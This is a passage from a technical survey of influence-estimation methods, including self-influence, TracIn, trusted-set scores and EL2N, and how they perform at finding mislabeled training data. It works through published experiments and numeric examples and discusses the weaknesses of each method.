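Schioppa and colleagues took a translation model trained on ordinary German–English sentence pairs. They shuffled the translations of 256 out of 4,096 of these pairs and ranked all 4,096 by self-influence. The AUROC for detecting the shuffled pairs was 0.94, although the model had never trained on them. It was about the same for a vision model on test images with flipped labels. "Self-influence" is a misnomer in both cases, because an example that wasn't used in training can't have influenced the model. The score seems to reflect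 a conflict between the example's label and what the model has learned from other data, which the loss also measures.

### Errors that support one another

The premise that few other examples support a wrong label matters much more. Suppose ten labels should all be 0, but four of them are recorded as 1. The fit is now 0.4, so the wrong labels have gradients of −0.6 and the correct ones 0.4. Their self-influence scores are 0.036 and 0.016, a ratio of only 2.25. In general, if a share p of the labels is wrong in the same way, the ratio is

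((1 − p)/p)².

The ratio is 81 when 10% of the labels are wrong, 16 at 20%, and 1 at 50%. Above 50%, the correct labels look more suspect than the wrong ones.

Whether self-influence can identify wrong labels depends on how common they are among examples that the model treats alike. If a labeling rule is wrong for only 2% of all messages but for most messages of one kind, the correctly labeled messages of that kind will have higher self-influence than the mislabeled ones. In real data, scores also vary for other reasons, such as the unusual wording in the spam test, so a ratio of 2.25 may not be enough to separate good labels from bad.

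Exact leave-one-out influence has this weakness too, as with the duplicated photograph in the previous section, so the approximation isn't the cause. Similar examples can have the same effect as copies. In an example by Yang and colleagues, two neighboring points are enough to keep a fitted curve in place when a third is deleted.

In *Make Every Example Count*, Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023) tested self-influence on real annotation errors in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google search queries with answers from Wikipedia. Experts had already judged a random sample of 205 examples. None of the wrong labels in the sample were in the top 20% of the self-influence ranking, and most were in its lowest and middle parts. The sample is small, but the ranking did worse than a random order would have. At the dataset's estimated error rate of 16%, the sample would contain about 33 wrong examples,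 and a random order would put six or seven of them in the top 20% on average.

The results were quite different for injected errors in the same dataset. When Bejan and colleagues changed the labels of a random 10% of examples, 94% of the changed examples were in the top 30% of the ranking. But only 29% were in the top 20%, so a reviewer who stopped there would have missed most of these errors too. Bejan and colleagues suspect that other kinds of outliers ranked highest, and rare or difficult examples with correct labels do tend to score high.

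They don't establish why the real errors ranked so low, but mutual support among examples with the same label is a plausible explanation. Many queries in Natural Questions are correctly labeled as having no answer. When an annotator overlooks an answer, the mistaken "no answer" label matches thousands of other examples, so the model can easily predict it.

Deleting the examples with the highest self-influence also had mixed results. Removing the top 10% of Natural Questions training examples lowered the share of exactly correct answers on the Natural Questions test set from 59.0% to 58.5%. Removing the top 5% raised the score on a different dataset, TriviaQA, from 16.1% to 19.0%. Bejan and colleagues hypothesize that a test set from the same source contains the same systematic errors, so learning those errors raises a model's score. If so, the score on such a test set is a poor measure of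 whether the cleaning worked.

The largest gain came from Paracrawl, a collection of 100 million German–English sentence pairs from the web that they describe as more than 90% noise. Training on only the 10% of pairs with the lowest self-influence raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 21.4 to 30.5. In Schioppa and colleagues' earlier experiment on the same data, keeping only the lowest 1% gave a score of 19.6, compared with 30.8 for the lowest 10%. They judged the pairs in the lowest 1% too simple to teach much, and many were very short phrases such as "Statistics Switzerland".

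### Accuracy of the estimate

The remaining premise is that the estimate tracks the effect of removing the example. It often doesn't for deep networks, but the previous section showed that it can still find random label errors. Schioppa and colleagues also trained a network with only 3,000 parameters, small enough to compute the full Hessian. Once the Arnoldi method used enough directions of curvature, it found mislabeled digits better than the exact Hessian did. They suggest that the exact inverse did worse because it greatly amplifies the gradient's components in directions with almost no curvature.

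TracIn isn't designed to estimate the effect of removing an example, yet with ten checkpoints it had the highest AUROC in every column of the table above. Good detection is therefore weak evidence that a method measures influence accurately, though papers on influence estimation often cite it as such.

### Agreement between training runs

A reviewer also needs to know whether a second training run would give the same list. Influence on other examples is unstable, as the previous section showed. In earlier work that Bejan and colleagues cite, two runs' lists of the 10% most influential examples overlapped by at most 33%, with a rank correlation below 0.07.

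Self-influence is much steadier. Bejan and colleagues fine-tuned LongT5, a language model for long texts, twice on Natural Questions, with a different batch size, data order and starting parameters. They then changed the model itself. The table gives the overlap between the two lists of examples with the top 10% of self-influence scores, with the rank correlation over the whole dataset in parentheses. Two random lists would overlap by 10%. They computed the scores with the Arnoldi method, using either the first or the last layers.

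| What differed between the two models | First layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, data order and starting parameters | 78% (0.78) | 88% (0.93) |
| Size (220 or 770 million parameters) | 68% (0.63) | 42% (0.43) |
| Type of attention | 61% (0.59) | 42% (0.29) |

TracIn did about as well in the first comparison, with an overlap of 87% for the last layers. Self-influence may differ from ordinary influence partly because it depends only on the length of one gradient, whereas influence on another example also depends on the angle between two gradients. On Paracrawl the lists were less stable, with overlaps between 41% and 65% depending on the method and layers. Since most of Paracrawl is noise, it may not matter much which noisy pairs come first.

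Changing the model altered the rankings more than changing the run did, especially for the last layers. These results suggest that a small model and a large one would disagree about more than half of the most suspect examples if the scores came from the last layers, and about a third if they came from the first. This disagreement matters when the small model is used to save money by ranking the data before the large one is trained on what is left.

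### Influence as a hypothesis test

*f-INE* (ICLR 2026) builds the randomness of training into its definition of influence. The training order can greatly affect an example's score. In an MNIST demonstration on the paper's poster, swapping two images of the same class in the training order cut one image's TracIn score from 9.9 to 3.9.

Averaging over many runs would reduce this noise, but it can hide a difference that matters. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1%, while removing another raises it by 1% in one run out of ten and has no effect in the others. The average effect is the same, but a developer who will train only once should probably remove the first, and one who will train many times and keep the best model should remove the second.

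The f-INE method asks instead how easily someone could tell, from a model's behavior, whether z was in its training data. Imagine a test that looks at the loss on z′ and guesses. Let α be how often it guesses "removed" when z was present, and β how often it guesses "present" when z had been removed. A stricter test lowers one error rate and raises the other. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a long series of small training steps makes this trade-off approach the one for two normal distributions with the same spread. A single number then describes it, the distance between their means:

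μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. If the best test has error rates of 5% and 20%, μ is about 2.5. If no test can beat guessing, μ is 0. A sign shows whether z raises or lowers the loss.

Estimating μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so the algorithm uses the steps of one run as a substitute. After each epoch, it takes one random batch of examples that includes z and another that doesn't, and computes how closely each batch's gradient matches the gradient of z′. It also trains a second model and subtracts that model's values, to remove trends that both runs share. The algorithm then tries every threshold for separating the values for batches with z from those for batches without it, and keeps the μ with the largest magnitude. But successive steps of one run are not independent, and keeping the most extreme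 of many values tends to exaggerate μ.

f-INE's scores are more repeatable. Consistency between two runs was measured as the number of examples both selected divided by the number either selected. The average was 0.94 for f-INE, 0.74 for TRAK (which compares gradients after compressing them with a random projection), and about 0.57 for both TracIn and influence functions. Two lists of equal length with a score of 0.57 still share about 72% of their entries.

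Better consistency brought almost no improvement in finding wrong labels. On MNIST with 20% of the labels randomly changed, f-INE's average recall was 0.05% better than TracIn's, 3.8% better than influence functions' and 13.9% better than TRAK's. On CIFAR-10, its recall was about the same as TracIn's, 14.0% better than influence functions' and 10.2% better than TRAK's. TRAK's scores were more consistent than TracIn's but worse at finding errors, so a method can make the same mistakes in every run. It would probably miss an error shared by many examples every time, because reshuffling the data doesn't remove the examples that support the error.

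### Different weights for different layers

Researchers often compute influence from only a few layers to save time and memory, and the best choice of layers seems to depend on the task. In Schioppa and colleagues' translation test, using only the last three layers of the decoder (the part that writes the translation) cut AUPRC from 0.54 to 0.29, compared with 0.06 for chance. For their fine-tuned vision model, the top 10% of the parameters did slightly better than all of them.

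Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, learn how much to rely on each layer. With TracIn, for example, they replace the plain gradient product with

Σⱼ wⱼ gⱼ(z) · gⱼ(z′),

where gⱼ is the part of the gradient that belongs to layer j and wⱼ is a weight that can't be negative. Nobody knows the true influences, so they have to find the weights without them. They compute scores between the training data and a separate set of examples, and adjust the weights so that the top few scores are as large as possible compared with the overall size of the scores.

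The reasoning is that only a few training examples matter much to any one prediction, so most scores are noise, and good weights make the few real influences stand out. If layer j responds to true influence with strength αⱼ and adds independent noise with variance σⱼ², its best weight is proportional to αⱼ/σⱼ². The weighting method assumes that the original top scores are roughly right, and Li and colleagues concede that the weights inherit some of the original method's biases. Learning the weights usually takes less than a minute.

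In one test, 10% of the labels in a set of 50,000 ImageNet photographs were corrupted, and the photographs were ranked by a normalized form of self-influence. With a ResNet-18 network, the weights raised TracIn's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.61 and TRAK's from 0.60 to 0.68. With a vision transformer, TracIn improved from 0.71 to 0.84 and TRAK from 0.80 to 0.83.

The unweighted scores show that the MNIST results don't carry over to every dataset. TracIn's 0.54 for the ResNet is barely better than chance, even though the errors were injected and the same method reached 0.997 on MNIST. Part of the reason may be that ImageNet has a thousand classes, so 50,000 photographs provide only about 50 per class. Many correct labels may therefore have nearly as little support from similar examples as the wrong ones do.

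## Influence on a trusted set of examples

When most of the data has the same error, self-influence points a reviewer to the correct labels instead of the wrong ones. A developer can also use influence to check whether a training example makes the model worse on a trusted set, which is a small set of examples that have verified labels and that the model hasn't trained on.

If six of ten labels that should all be 0 are recorded as 1, a model that is again a single number settles at the mean, 0.6. The gradient is −0.4 for a wrong label and 0.6 for a correct one. A trusted example with the label 0 also has a gradient of 0.6, so the influence on it is ⅒ × 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.024 for a wrong label and ⅒ × 0.6 × 0.6 = +0.036 for a correct one. In this model, the sign of the influence separates correct labels from wrong ones however many are wrong, because a wrong label always pulls the fit away from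 the trusted label.

This works only if the trusted label is right. If someone had mistakenly recorded it as 1, every sign would reverse. The trusted set also has to cover the kinds of cases where the errors occur. A set of ordinary emails is little help in finding errors from a labeling rule that fails only on newsletters.

The choice of trusted set also reflects what the developer wants from the model. *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance* (2020) trained BERT to classify the sentiment of movie reviews but measured the influence of those reviews on 200 electronics reviews. Removing the 1% of movie reviews with the most negative average influence and retraining improved accuracy on other electronics reviews. The removed reviews were harmful for this goal, though many of them may have had correct labels.

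### Summed, absolute and class-based scores

A training example z has a separate influence I(z, v) on every trusted example v. To rank z, a developer has to turn these numbers into one, and there are three common ways to do it. With m trusted examples, of which mₖ belong to class k, they are

summed score (marginal influence): S(z) = Σᵥ I(z, v)

average absolute score: A(z) = (1/m) Σᵥ |I(z, v)|

class-based score: C(z) = the lowest value, over all classes k, of (1/mₖ) Σ I(z, v) for v in class k.

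Suppose z has an influence of +3 on one trusted example and −3 on another. The two offset each other when summed, which is known as cancellation. The summed score is therefore 0, the same as for an example with no effect, while the average absolute score is 3. The sum is adequate if the developer only wants to know whether to delete z, since deleting it would leave the total loss on the trusted set about the same. But someone using the sum to look for wrong labels could miss z, even though it does serious damage on part of the trusted set.

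The absolute score avoids cancellation by discarding the sign, so it can't distinguish harm from help. An example with influences of +3 and +3 gets the same score as one with −3 and −3. Myrtakis and colleagues credit this score to Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. Yet that paper's stated goal was to find "harmful" examples whose removal makes the retrained model more accurate, which requires the sign.

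The absolute score also takes more computation. For the summed score, a developer can add up the gradients of all the trusted examples first and compare each training example with the total. The class-based score needs one such total per class, while the absolute score requires comparing each training example with every trusted example.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*, proposed the class-based score after looking at where the noise in ordinary influence scores comes from. They analyzed gradients from a network's last layer, where the product of two examples' gradients splits into two factors:

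(similarity of the two inputs' features) × (p − y) · (p′ − y′).

Here p and p′ are the predicted probabilities for the two examples, and y and y′ have a 1 for the recorded class and a 0 for the others. If both examples have the same label, the second factor can't be negative. If the labels differ, it can have either sign, and it shrinks quickly as the model becomes confident about both.

Suppose a model classifies photographs as cat, dog or horse, and gives each photograph a probability of 0.8 for the animal it shows and 0.1 for each of the other two. The trusted set has one photograph of each animal. Let the feature similarity be 1 between two cats and 0.2 between different animals. The table shows the gradient products for a training photograph of a cat, first with the wrong label and then with the right one.

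| | Cat labeled "dog" | Cat labeled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the trusted cat | −0.240 | 0.060 |
| Influence on the trusted dog | 0.054 | −0.006 |
| Influence on the trusted horse | −0.006 | −0.006 |
| Summed score | −0.192 | 0.048 |
| Average absolute score | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Class-based score | −0.240 | −0.006 |

The wrong label teaches the model to favor "dog", which mainly hurts it on the trusted cat and slightly helps it on the trusted dog. All three scores can be used to distinguish the two versions. A high absolute score is suspicious, as is a low summed or class-based score. Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm therefore sorts examples by class-based score from lowest to highest, so a reviewer starts with the most suspicious.

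If the features did not distinguish the animals at all, every similarity would be 1, and the influences of the wrong label would be −0.24, +0.27 and −0.03. These sum to zero, but the class-based score would still be −0.24.

Real data shows a similar pattern. Nguyen and colleagues found that for pairs of correctly labeled film reviews from opposite classes, the gradient products clustered around zero and were about equally likely to be positive or negative. For pairs from the same class, they were almost always positive. When the researchers injected random errors into four datasets of text and code, the class-based versions of influence functions, TracIn and plain gradient products found errors more accurately and with less variation than the original versions. Cosine similarity did not benefit from the change. It divides out the length of the gradients, which discards useful information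 because mislabeled examples tend to have long gradients.

The class-based score requires trusted examples from every class, so a dataset with a thousand classes takes a lot of checking. If each class has only a few trusted examples, the averages are noisy, and the lowest of the thousand may be low by chance.

### One estimator, four signals

Myrtakis and colleagues presented the first direct comparison of these scores at a workshop in 2024. They computed self-influence and all three trusted-set scores with TracIn, so the choice of estimator could not explain differences between the scores. They used TracIn gradients from the last layer only. From each of three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and three tabular ones (Jannis, Forest Cover and Epsilon), they drew a 10% sample and used four fifths of it for training and the rest as the trusted set. They trained three kinds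 of network from scratch on the tabular data and fine-tuned three pretrained networks on the images. In the main tests, 10% of the training examples were bad. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

The measure was F1, calculated by flagging as many of the top-ranked examples as there were bad examples, so a random ranking scores about 0.1 when 10% of the examples are bad.

Self-influence was the best signal for uniform label noise in both tabular and image data. It did better as the error rate rose from 1% to 30%, but some of this improvement is automatic, since the F1 of a random order rises from 0.01 to 0.30 over the same range. Self-influence did much worse when the errors affected a single class, particularly for networks trained from scratch. This may be partly due to a lower overall error rate, because changing 10% of the labels in one of ten equal classes affects only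 1% of the dataset. Errors concentrated in one class also reinforce one another during training, which lowers their self-influence.

The summed score came last, which Myrtakis and colleagues attribute to cancellation. The sort order is another possible reason. They describe ranking every signal from high to low, on the assumption that bad examples score higher. But by their own definition, positive influence helps the model, so the top of the summed ranking would hold the most helpful examples. The class-based score has the same problem, since the paper that introduced it sorts from low to high. The formula printed for it also counts only trusted examples whose class matches the recorded label of z, which leaves out the true class of a mislabeled example. If the code follows the description, the comparison is fair for self-influence and the absolute score, but not for the summed and class-based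 scores.

Myrtakis and colleagues also tested whether the signals could find inputs that didn't belong, and none did so reliably. They made one class rare in each table by removing most of its examples. To each image collection they added a cluster of pictures from a different dataset, labeled as one of the collection's own classes. In other tests they changed the brightness of some images or added stripes. Self-influence and the absolute score found the rare class in Epsilon, which has only two classes. In Jannis and Forest Cover, which have more, F1 was close to zero. All four signals failed on the added pictures and the altered images.

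Looking at each epoch separately helped with the rare classes. With one of the networks, self-influence from the first of ten epochs found every rare example in Jannis and reached an F1 of about 0.6 in Forest Cover. TracIn's sum over all epochs had hidden this. A developer still has to guess which epoch to use.

The networks got almost none of the rare examples right, but they classified the foreign pictures with 100% accuracy. (The table with these accuracies appears to swap the two groups' names, calling the foreign pictures "near" anomalies and the rare classes "far" ones, contrary to the text.) Pictures that a network has learned perfectly have small gradients, which is one reason influence misses them.

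### What a trusted set adds

*Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares self-influence and influence on a validation set more cleanly, because it uses a single estimator, Diff-In, for both. Diff-In estimates how an example's influence changes from one training step to the next, including the effect of curvature, and adds up the changes. The paper also treats examples with negative influence on the validation set as suspect.

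They gave 20% of the training examples wrong labels at random and counted how many of these were in the top 20% of each ranking. In CIFAR-100, the top 20% by self-influence contained 91.4% of the errors, compared with 84.3% for influence on the validation set. In ImageNet the figures were 53.6% and 47.2%. In Tiny-ImageNet and in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the two were within half a point, at 86% to 88%. For random errors, then, verified labels seem to add nothing that the training data doesn't already provide. The case for a trusted set is stronger when errors resemble one another.

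*Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the trusted-set approach on human errors, using the labels that online workers gave to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The standard methods did badly. The table gives AUROC, and "LiSSA" in it means the influence function approximated with LiSSA.

| Method | CIFAR-10, majority vote | CIFAR-10, one worker | CIFAR-10, worst label | CIFAR-100 |
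|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| LiSSA, final model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| LiSSA, best checkpoint | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Ye and colleagues' method | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

During training, detection rose and fell with validation accuracy, and it got worse once the model had fitted the wrong labels. A trusted set doesn't prevent this, because a mislabeled example that the model has memorized has a small gradient and therefore little influence on the trusted examples.

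Ye and colleagues blame a different step in the calculation, the straight-line estimate of the loss on a trusted example. Where that loss curves sharply, the estimate is wrong even if the parameter change is exactly right. Their remedy is to tune the model on the trusted set until it reaches a flat minimum, a region where small parameter changes hardly affect the loss. They then score each training example by

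gᵀ H⁻¹ g,

where g is the example's gradient in the tuned model and H is the Hessian of the loss on the trusted set. This has the same form as self-influence, and it no longer measures whether z helps or harms any trusted example. It measures how strongly z conflicts with a model that has learned from verified labels.

Most of the improvement seems to come from that change of model and formula. Tuning to an ordinary minimum instead of a flat one lowered AUROC by only about a point. At the flat minimum, the standard signed influence scored 0.42, worse than chance. The main comparison doesn't include the simpler method of ranking training examples by their loss in the tuned model.

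### Rankings that answer different questions

Two influence methods often rank the same data differently, and researchers have usually put this down to approximation error. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that the methods are often estimating different things. On their account, a question about influence is complete only when it specifies three choices:

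- the behavior measure, such as the loss on a trusted example, its logit or its margin;
- the intervention, such as removing z or giving it slightly more weight;
- the training process that follows, such as a single gradient step or retraining to a new minimum.

The influence of z is then the behavior measure after the intervention and training, minus its current value, averaged over any randomness. Two methods that differ in the intervention, the training process or the behavior measure can give different results even if both are exact. Bae and colleagues had already separated what the influence function estimates from its estimation errors, mainly by looking at the training process. The new framework adds the choice of behavior measure, for which earlier work had mostly used the loss by default.

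To separate the two causes of disagreement, Li and colleagues needed a model for which they could compute the right answers, so they trained regularized logistic regression, which has a single minimum, on Fashion-MNIST. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated orders. With everything else fixed, switching from the loss to the margin gave a τ of 0.75, and switching from the loss to the logit gave 0.41. Ranking examples by the effect of removing them gave almost the same order as ranking them by the effect of a tiny amount of extra weight (0.98), but the agreement fell to 0.77 for a larger weight. The biggest disagreement came from the training process. Rankings based on one gradient step and on the inverse Hessian had a τ of 0.04, so they were practically unrelated even for this simple model.

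The estimates also have approximation error. With all three choices fixed, they agreed less closely with their own exact references as the intervention got larger.

They then tested whether the behavior measure matters for finding wrong labels. They trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with uniform label noise and used another 5,000 images, 500 from each class, as the trusted set. The table gives AUPRC with 20% of the labels wrong, where a random order scores 0.198. "Final gradients" is the gradient product from the final model, without a Hessian or earlier checkpoints.

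| Method | Loss | Logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final gradients | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| Inverse Hessian (LiSSA) | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

Measuring the logit instead of the loss raised TracIn's score from 0.349 to 0.602 but lowered LiSSA's from 0.535 to 0.421, so the choice between loss and logit determined which method scored higher.

TracIn's result with the loss also shows why one summary number isn't enough. Its AUROC was 0.501, which is chance, but 54% of the examples in the top tenth of its ranking were mislabeled, compared with 20% of the whole dataset. The rest of the ranking was misleading, which pulled the AUROC down to chance. With the logit instead of the loss, 83% of the top tenth were mislabeled.

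The derivatives may explain part of this. For a trusted cat, the derivative of the loss with respect to the cat logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives to "cat". It is −0.8 if p is 0.2 but only −0.01 if p is 0.99, so a few trusted examples that the model gets wrong can dominate a loss-based score. The derivative of the logit itself is always 1, so every trusted example counts. However, the logit ignores the competing classes. If a training example raises the logits for cat, dog and horse by the same amount, the probabilities don't change, but the example still counts as helpful under the logit measure. The margin accounts for the strongest competing class. None of this explains why the inverse Hessian does better with the loss than with the logit, and Li and colleagues don't establish the reason.

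TracIn did best with the logit at every error rate from 5% to 40% and on all four network architectures. LiSSA did best with the loss when 5% or 10% of the labels were wrong, and with the margin from 20% upward. In the same researchers' tests on language models, the best measure also depended on the kind of error. A developer could choose a measure by deliberately changing some labels and seeing which measure finds them, though the injected errors may not resemble the real ones.

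Better detection also seemed to produce better models. Removing the top 10% of examples in TracIn's ranking and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.2 points when the ranking used the logit and by 1.1 points when it used the loss. These figures are rough because each averages three retrainings. For example, removing a random 1% of the data lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, more than removing a random 10% did, which can only be noise.

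### Leaving out the Hessian

In *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue for leaving out the inverse Hessian, which is hard to compute. Their method, Inner Product, replaces the inverse with the identity matrix, which amounts to using TracIn with only the final checkpoint, and sums the result over the trusted set.

Their argument starts from the damping constant λ. A larger λ brings the inverse closer to a multiple of the identity, while a small λ leaves the inverse unstable. The plain product may get the size of an influence wrong, but they argue that it usually gets the sign right, which is what matters for cleaning data. They expect the product to fail on undertrained models, whose gradients are still unstable.

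On a toy problem with 200 points in two interlocking half-moons, 20 of them mislabeled, the plain product clearly separated the mislabeled points from the rest, while the influence function mixed them together. For a linear model on easier data, the two methods agreed almost perfectly.

The larger test used human labeling errors in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of animal photographs. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-34, removed the 5% of examples that each method scored as most harmful, and retrained five times. The table gives test accuracy averaged over five sets of labels, three of them for CIFAR-10.

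| Examples removed by | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 80.90% |
| TracIn | 80.07% |
| EK-FAC | 81.26% |
| LiSSA | 82.05% |
| Inner Product | 82.27% |
| Self-influence, final model | 82.45% |
| Inner Product, averaged over five altered models | 82.93% |

Inner Product did about as well as LiSSA, and self-influence did about as well as both without any trusted labels. CIFAR-100 accounts for about 60% of Inner Product's average gain. The last row averages the scores from five variants of the model, each made by randomly dropping some of its parameters. Its results, including the standard deviations, are identical to two decimal places for dropout rates of 1%, 10% and 50%, so the dropout setting may well have had no effect.

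In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, with the loss as the measure, LiSSA was clearly better at finding errors than "final gradients", which is essentially the same method as Inner Product. So the identity matrix is a reasonable substitute that needs little compute, but the evidence that it beats a good approximation of the Hessian is weak.

The relative saving in time is also smaller than the reported times suggest. For CIFAR-10, Inner Product took 0.03 seconds and LiSSA took 7.67, but these times exclude the roughly 65 seconds both methods need to compute the gradients.

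TracIn was the only method in the table that did worse than removing nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest that a training example can help the trusted set at one checkpoint and harm it at another, so the terms cancel when TracIn adds them up. This would fit with TracIn's success when it sums self-influence over checkpoints, where no term can be negative, but it fits less well with Li and colleagues' results for the logit, where adding checkpoints greatly improved detection.

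### Errors concentrated in one class

Annotators may also make more errors for one group than for others. A model trained on such labels can treat the group unfairly, and a fairness rule that compares predictions with the recorded labels won't reveal the problem. *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) simulated this bias with the 4s and 9s from MNIST, relabeling 20% of the 9s as 4s and leaving the labels of the 4s unchanged. The paper trained a small convolutional network on this data, then averaged each training image's influence over the test images that the network got wrong, using only the diagonal of the Hessian to compute influence.

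One threshold flagged almost 90% of the changed labels and only 0.4% of the others. About 1,190 of the 11,791 labels were wrong, so roughly 96% of the flagged images were mislabeled. The researchers chose this threshold from a plot of the known errors, but a developer would have to choose one without knowing which labels were wrong.

Averaging over many test images matters here because correctly labeled training images can harm the prediction on a single one. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a network on the original MNIST labels and examined one 4 that it had misread as a 2. The most harmful training images for that prediction were correctly labeled 2s that looked like the 4.

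The method did less well on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, to negative, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18. The changed labels still tended to have more harmful scores, but many correct ones did too. For one misclassified X-ray, three of the ten most harmful training images had changed labels. They consider this better than chance, but if 20% of all the labels had been wrong, ten random picks would include three or more wrong ones about a third of the time. They suspect that the network hadn't fully learned the task and that a Hessian from the last layer alone was too crude. Some of the X-rays scored as harmful had odd patterns or artifacts, so a radiologist might have wanted to look at them anyway.

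## Loss and gradient size as simpler signals

Computing influence requires gradients, and often an approximate Hessian or a set of verified labels. Training already produces a simpler signal, the loss on each example. A developer can sort the training set by loss and check the highest-loss examples first. Koh and Liang used this ordering as a baseline in their spam test.

Using loss to find mislabeled data relies on the small-loss assumption, that a model learns correct labels sooner than wrong ones, so a high loss suggests a wrong label for at least part of training. *MisDetect* (Deng, Chai and colleagues, 2024) explains why this should happen. Each training step follows the average gradient of a batch. If most labels are correct, the gradients from correctly labeled examples largely agree and dominate the average, so the step lowers their loss more than the loss on mislabeled ones. George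 and colleagues note that such signals can fail when the model can't find the regularities in the data, for instance because too many labels are wrong.

### Three scores

Let p be the vector of predicted probabilities, and let y have a 1 for the recorded label and a 0 for every other class. If p(label) is the probability of the recorded label, the three scores are

loss: −ln p(label)

EL2N: ‖p − y‖

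GraNd: ‖∇L(z, θ)‖

EL2N (error L2-norm) is the length of the prediction error, and GraNd (gradient normed) is the length of the loss gradient. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) proposed both and defined them as averages over training runs with different random choices. Its experiments averaged ten runs because scores from a single network worked less well.

Loss and EL2N usually rank examples similarly, but the loss depends only on the probability of the recorded label, while EL2N also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the other labels. With three classes, if the recorded label gets 0.1 and the other two get 0.45 each, the loss is 2.30 and the square of EL2N is 1.22. If the recorded label gets 0.2 and one other label gets 0.8, the loss is lower, at 1.61, but the square of EL2N is higher, at 1.28. EL2N therefore gives more weight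 to cases where the model puts most of the remaining probability on one label. EL2N also can't exceed √2, whereas the loss has no upper limit, so a single very confident mistake affects an average of EL2N scores less than an average of losses.

The argument for GraNd starts from a single training step. Leaving z out of a step with step size η changes how fast the loss on another example z′ falls by at most

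η ‖∇L(z′, θ)‖ ‖∇L(z, θ)‖.

An example with a small gradient at a training step can't have much effect on any other example in that step. An example with a large gradient may still have little effect, because its gradient can be at right angles to other examples' gradients or cancel against them.

### The same score for valuable and bad examples

Paul and colleagues wanted to shrink datasets, so they removed the examples with the lowest scores. Using EL2N scores from early in training, they could drop half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. Someone looking for errors would instead check the examples with the highest scores.

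The two uses conflict only near the top of the score range. Paul and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 images by EL2N score and trained networks on a sliding window of 40% of the images, moving from the lowest scores to the highest. Accuracy rose as the window moved up, but the best window left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images. After they randomized 10% of the labels, the best window left out more. So wrong labels are concentrated at the highest scores, just above difficult examples that are worth keeping. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection*, warn that a simple EL2N cut-off may discard these difficult examples along with the mislabeled ones.

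### How the scores relate to self-influence

Suppose a classifier's last layer multiplies a feature vector h by a weight matrix W, with no bias term, so the logits are Wh. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is p − y. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is

(p − y) hᵀ.

Each entry of this matrix is one component of the error times one component of h. Squaring the entries and adding them up gives

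‖(p − y) hᵀ‖² = ‖p − y‖² ‖h‖².

The squared last-layer gradient is therefore the squared prediction error times the squared length of the feature vector. (A bias term would add 1 to ‖h‖².) Putting this into the TracIn formula gives the last-layer self-influence

Σᵢ ηᵢ ‖pᵢ − y‖² ‖hᵢ‖²,

where pᵢ and hᵢ are the predictions and features at checkpoint i. This is a weighted sum of squared prediction errors. It also takes little more compute than the loss, since a forward pass (running the model on the example) produces both pᵢ and hᵢ.

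Paul and colleagues derived EL2N from GraNd by assuming that the gradients of different logits are roughly at right angles and similar in length, both across logits and across examples. In the last layer, the gradients are exactly at right angles because each logit has its own row of W, and for a given example they all have length ‖h‖. The only remaining assumption is that the feature vectors of different examples are equally long.

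That assumption can matter a lot. Suppose a model predicts probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three classes. If the correct label is class 1 but the example is labeled class 3, the error is (0.7, 0.2, −0.9), with a squared length of 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.81 = 1.34. With the correct label, the error is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), with a squared length of 0.14. The last column of the table shows a correctly labeled example with the same predictions but a squared feature length of 10 instead of 1.

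| | Wrong label | Correct label | Correct label, longer features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.30 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Squared error (EL2N²) | 1.34 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Squared last-layer gradient | 1.34 | 0.14 | 1.40 |

The correctly labeled example with the larger feature norm now looks slightly more suspect than the mislabeled one, although its loss hasn't changed. This could easily happen in a model that uses word counts as features, because a long email's feature vector has a larger norm than a short one's.

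The identity connects these scores to an estimate of self-influence, not to the actual effect of leaving an example out. Paul and colleagues compared EL2N and GraNd with Feldman and Zhang's memorization values, which measure how much worse models do on an example when they haven't trained on it. On CIFAR-100, neither score correlated with the memorization values.

### What the inverse Hessian adds

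The influence function divides by curvature, which the gradient's length ignores. *DIPBox* (2026) states how far apart the two can be. If g is the gradient and the smallest curvature in any direction is μ > 0, then

gᵀ H⁻¹ g ≤ ‖g‖²/μ.

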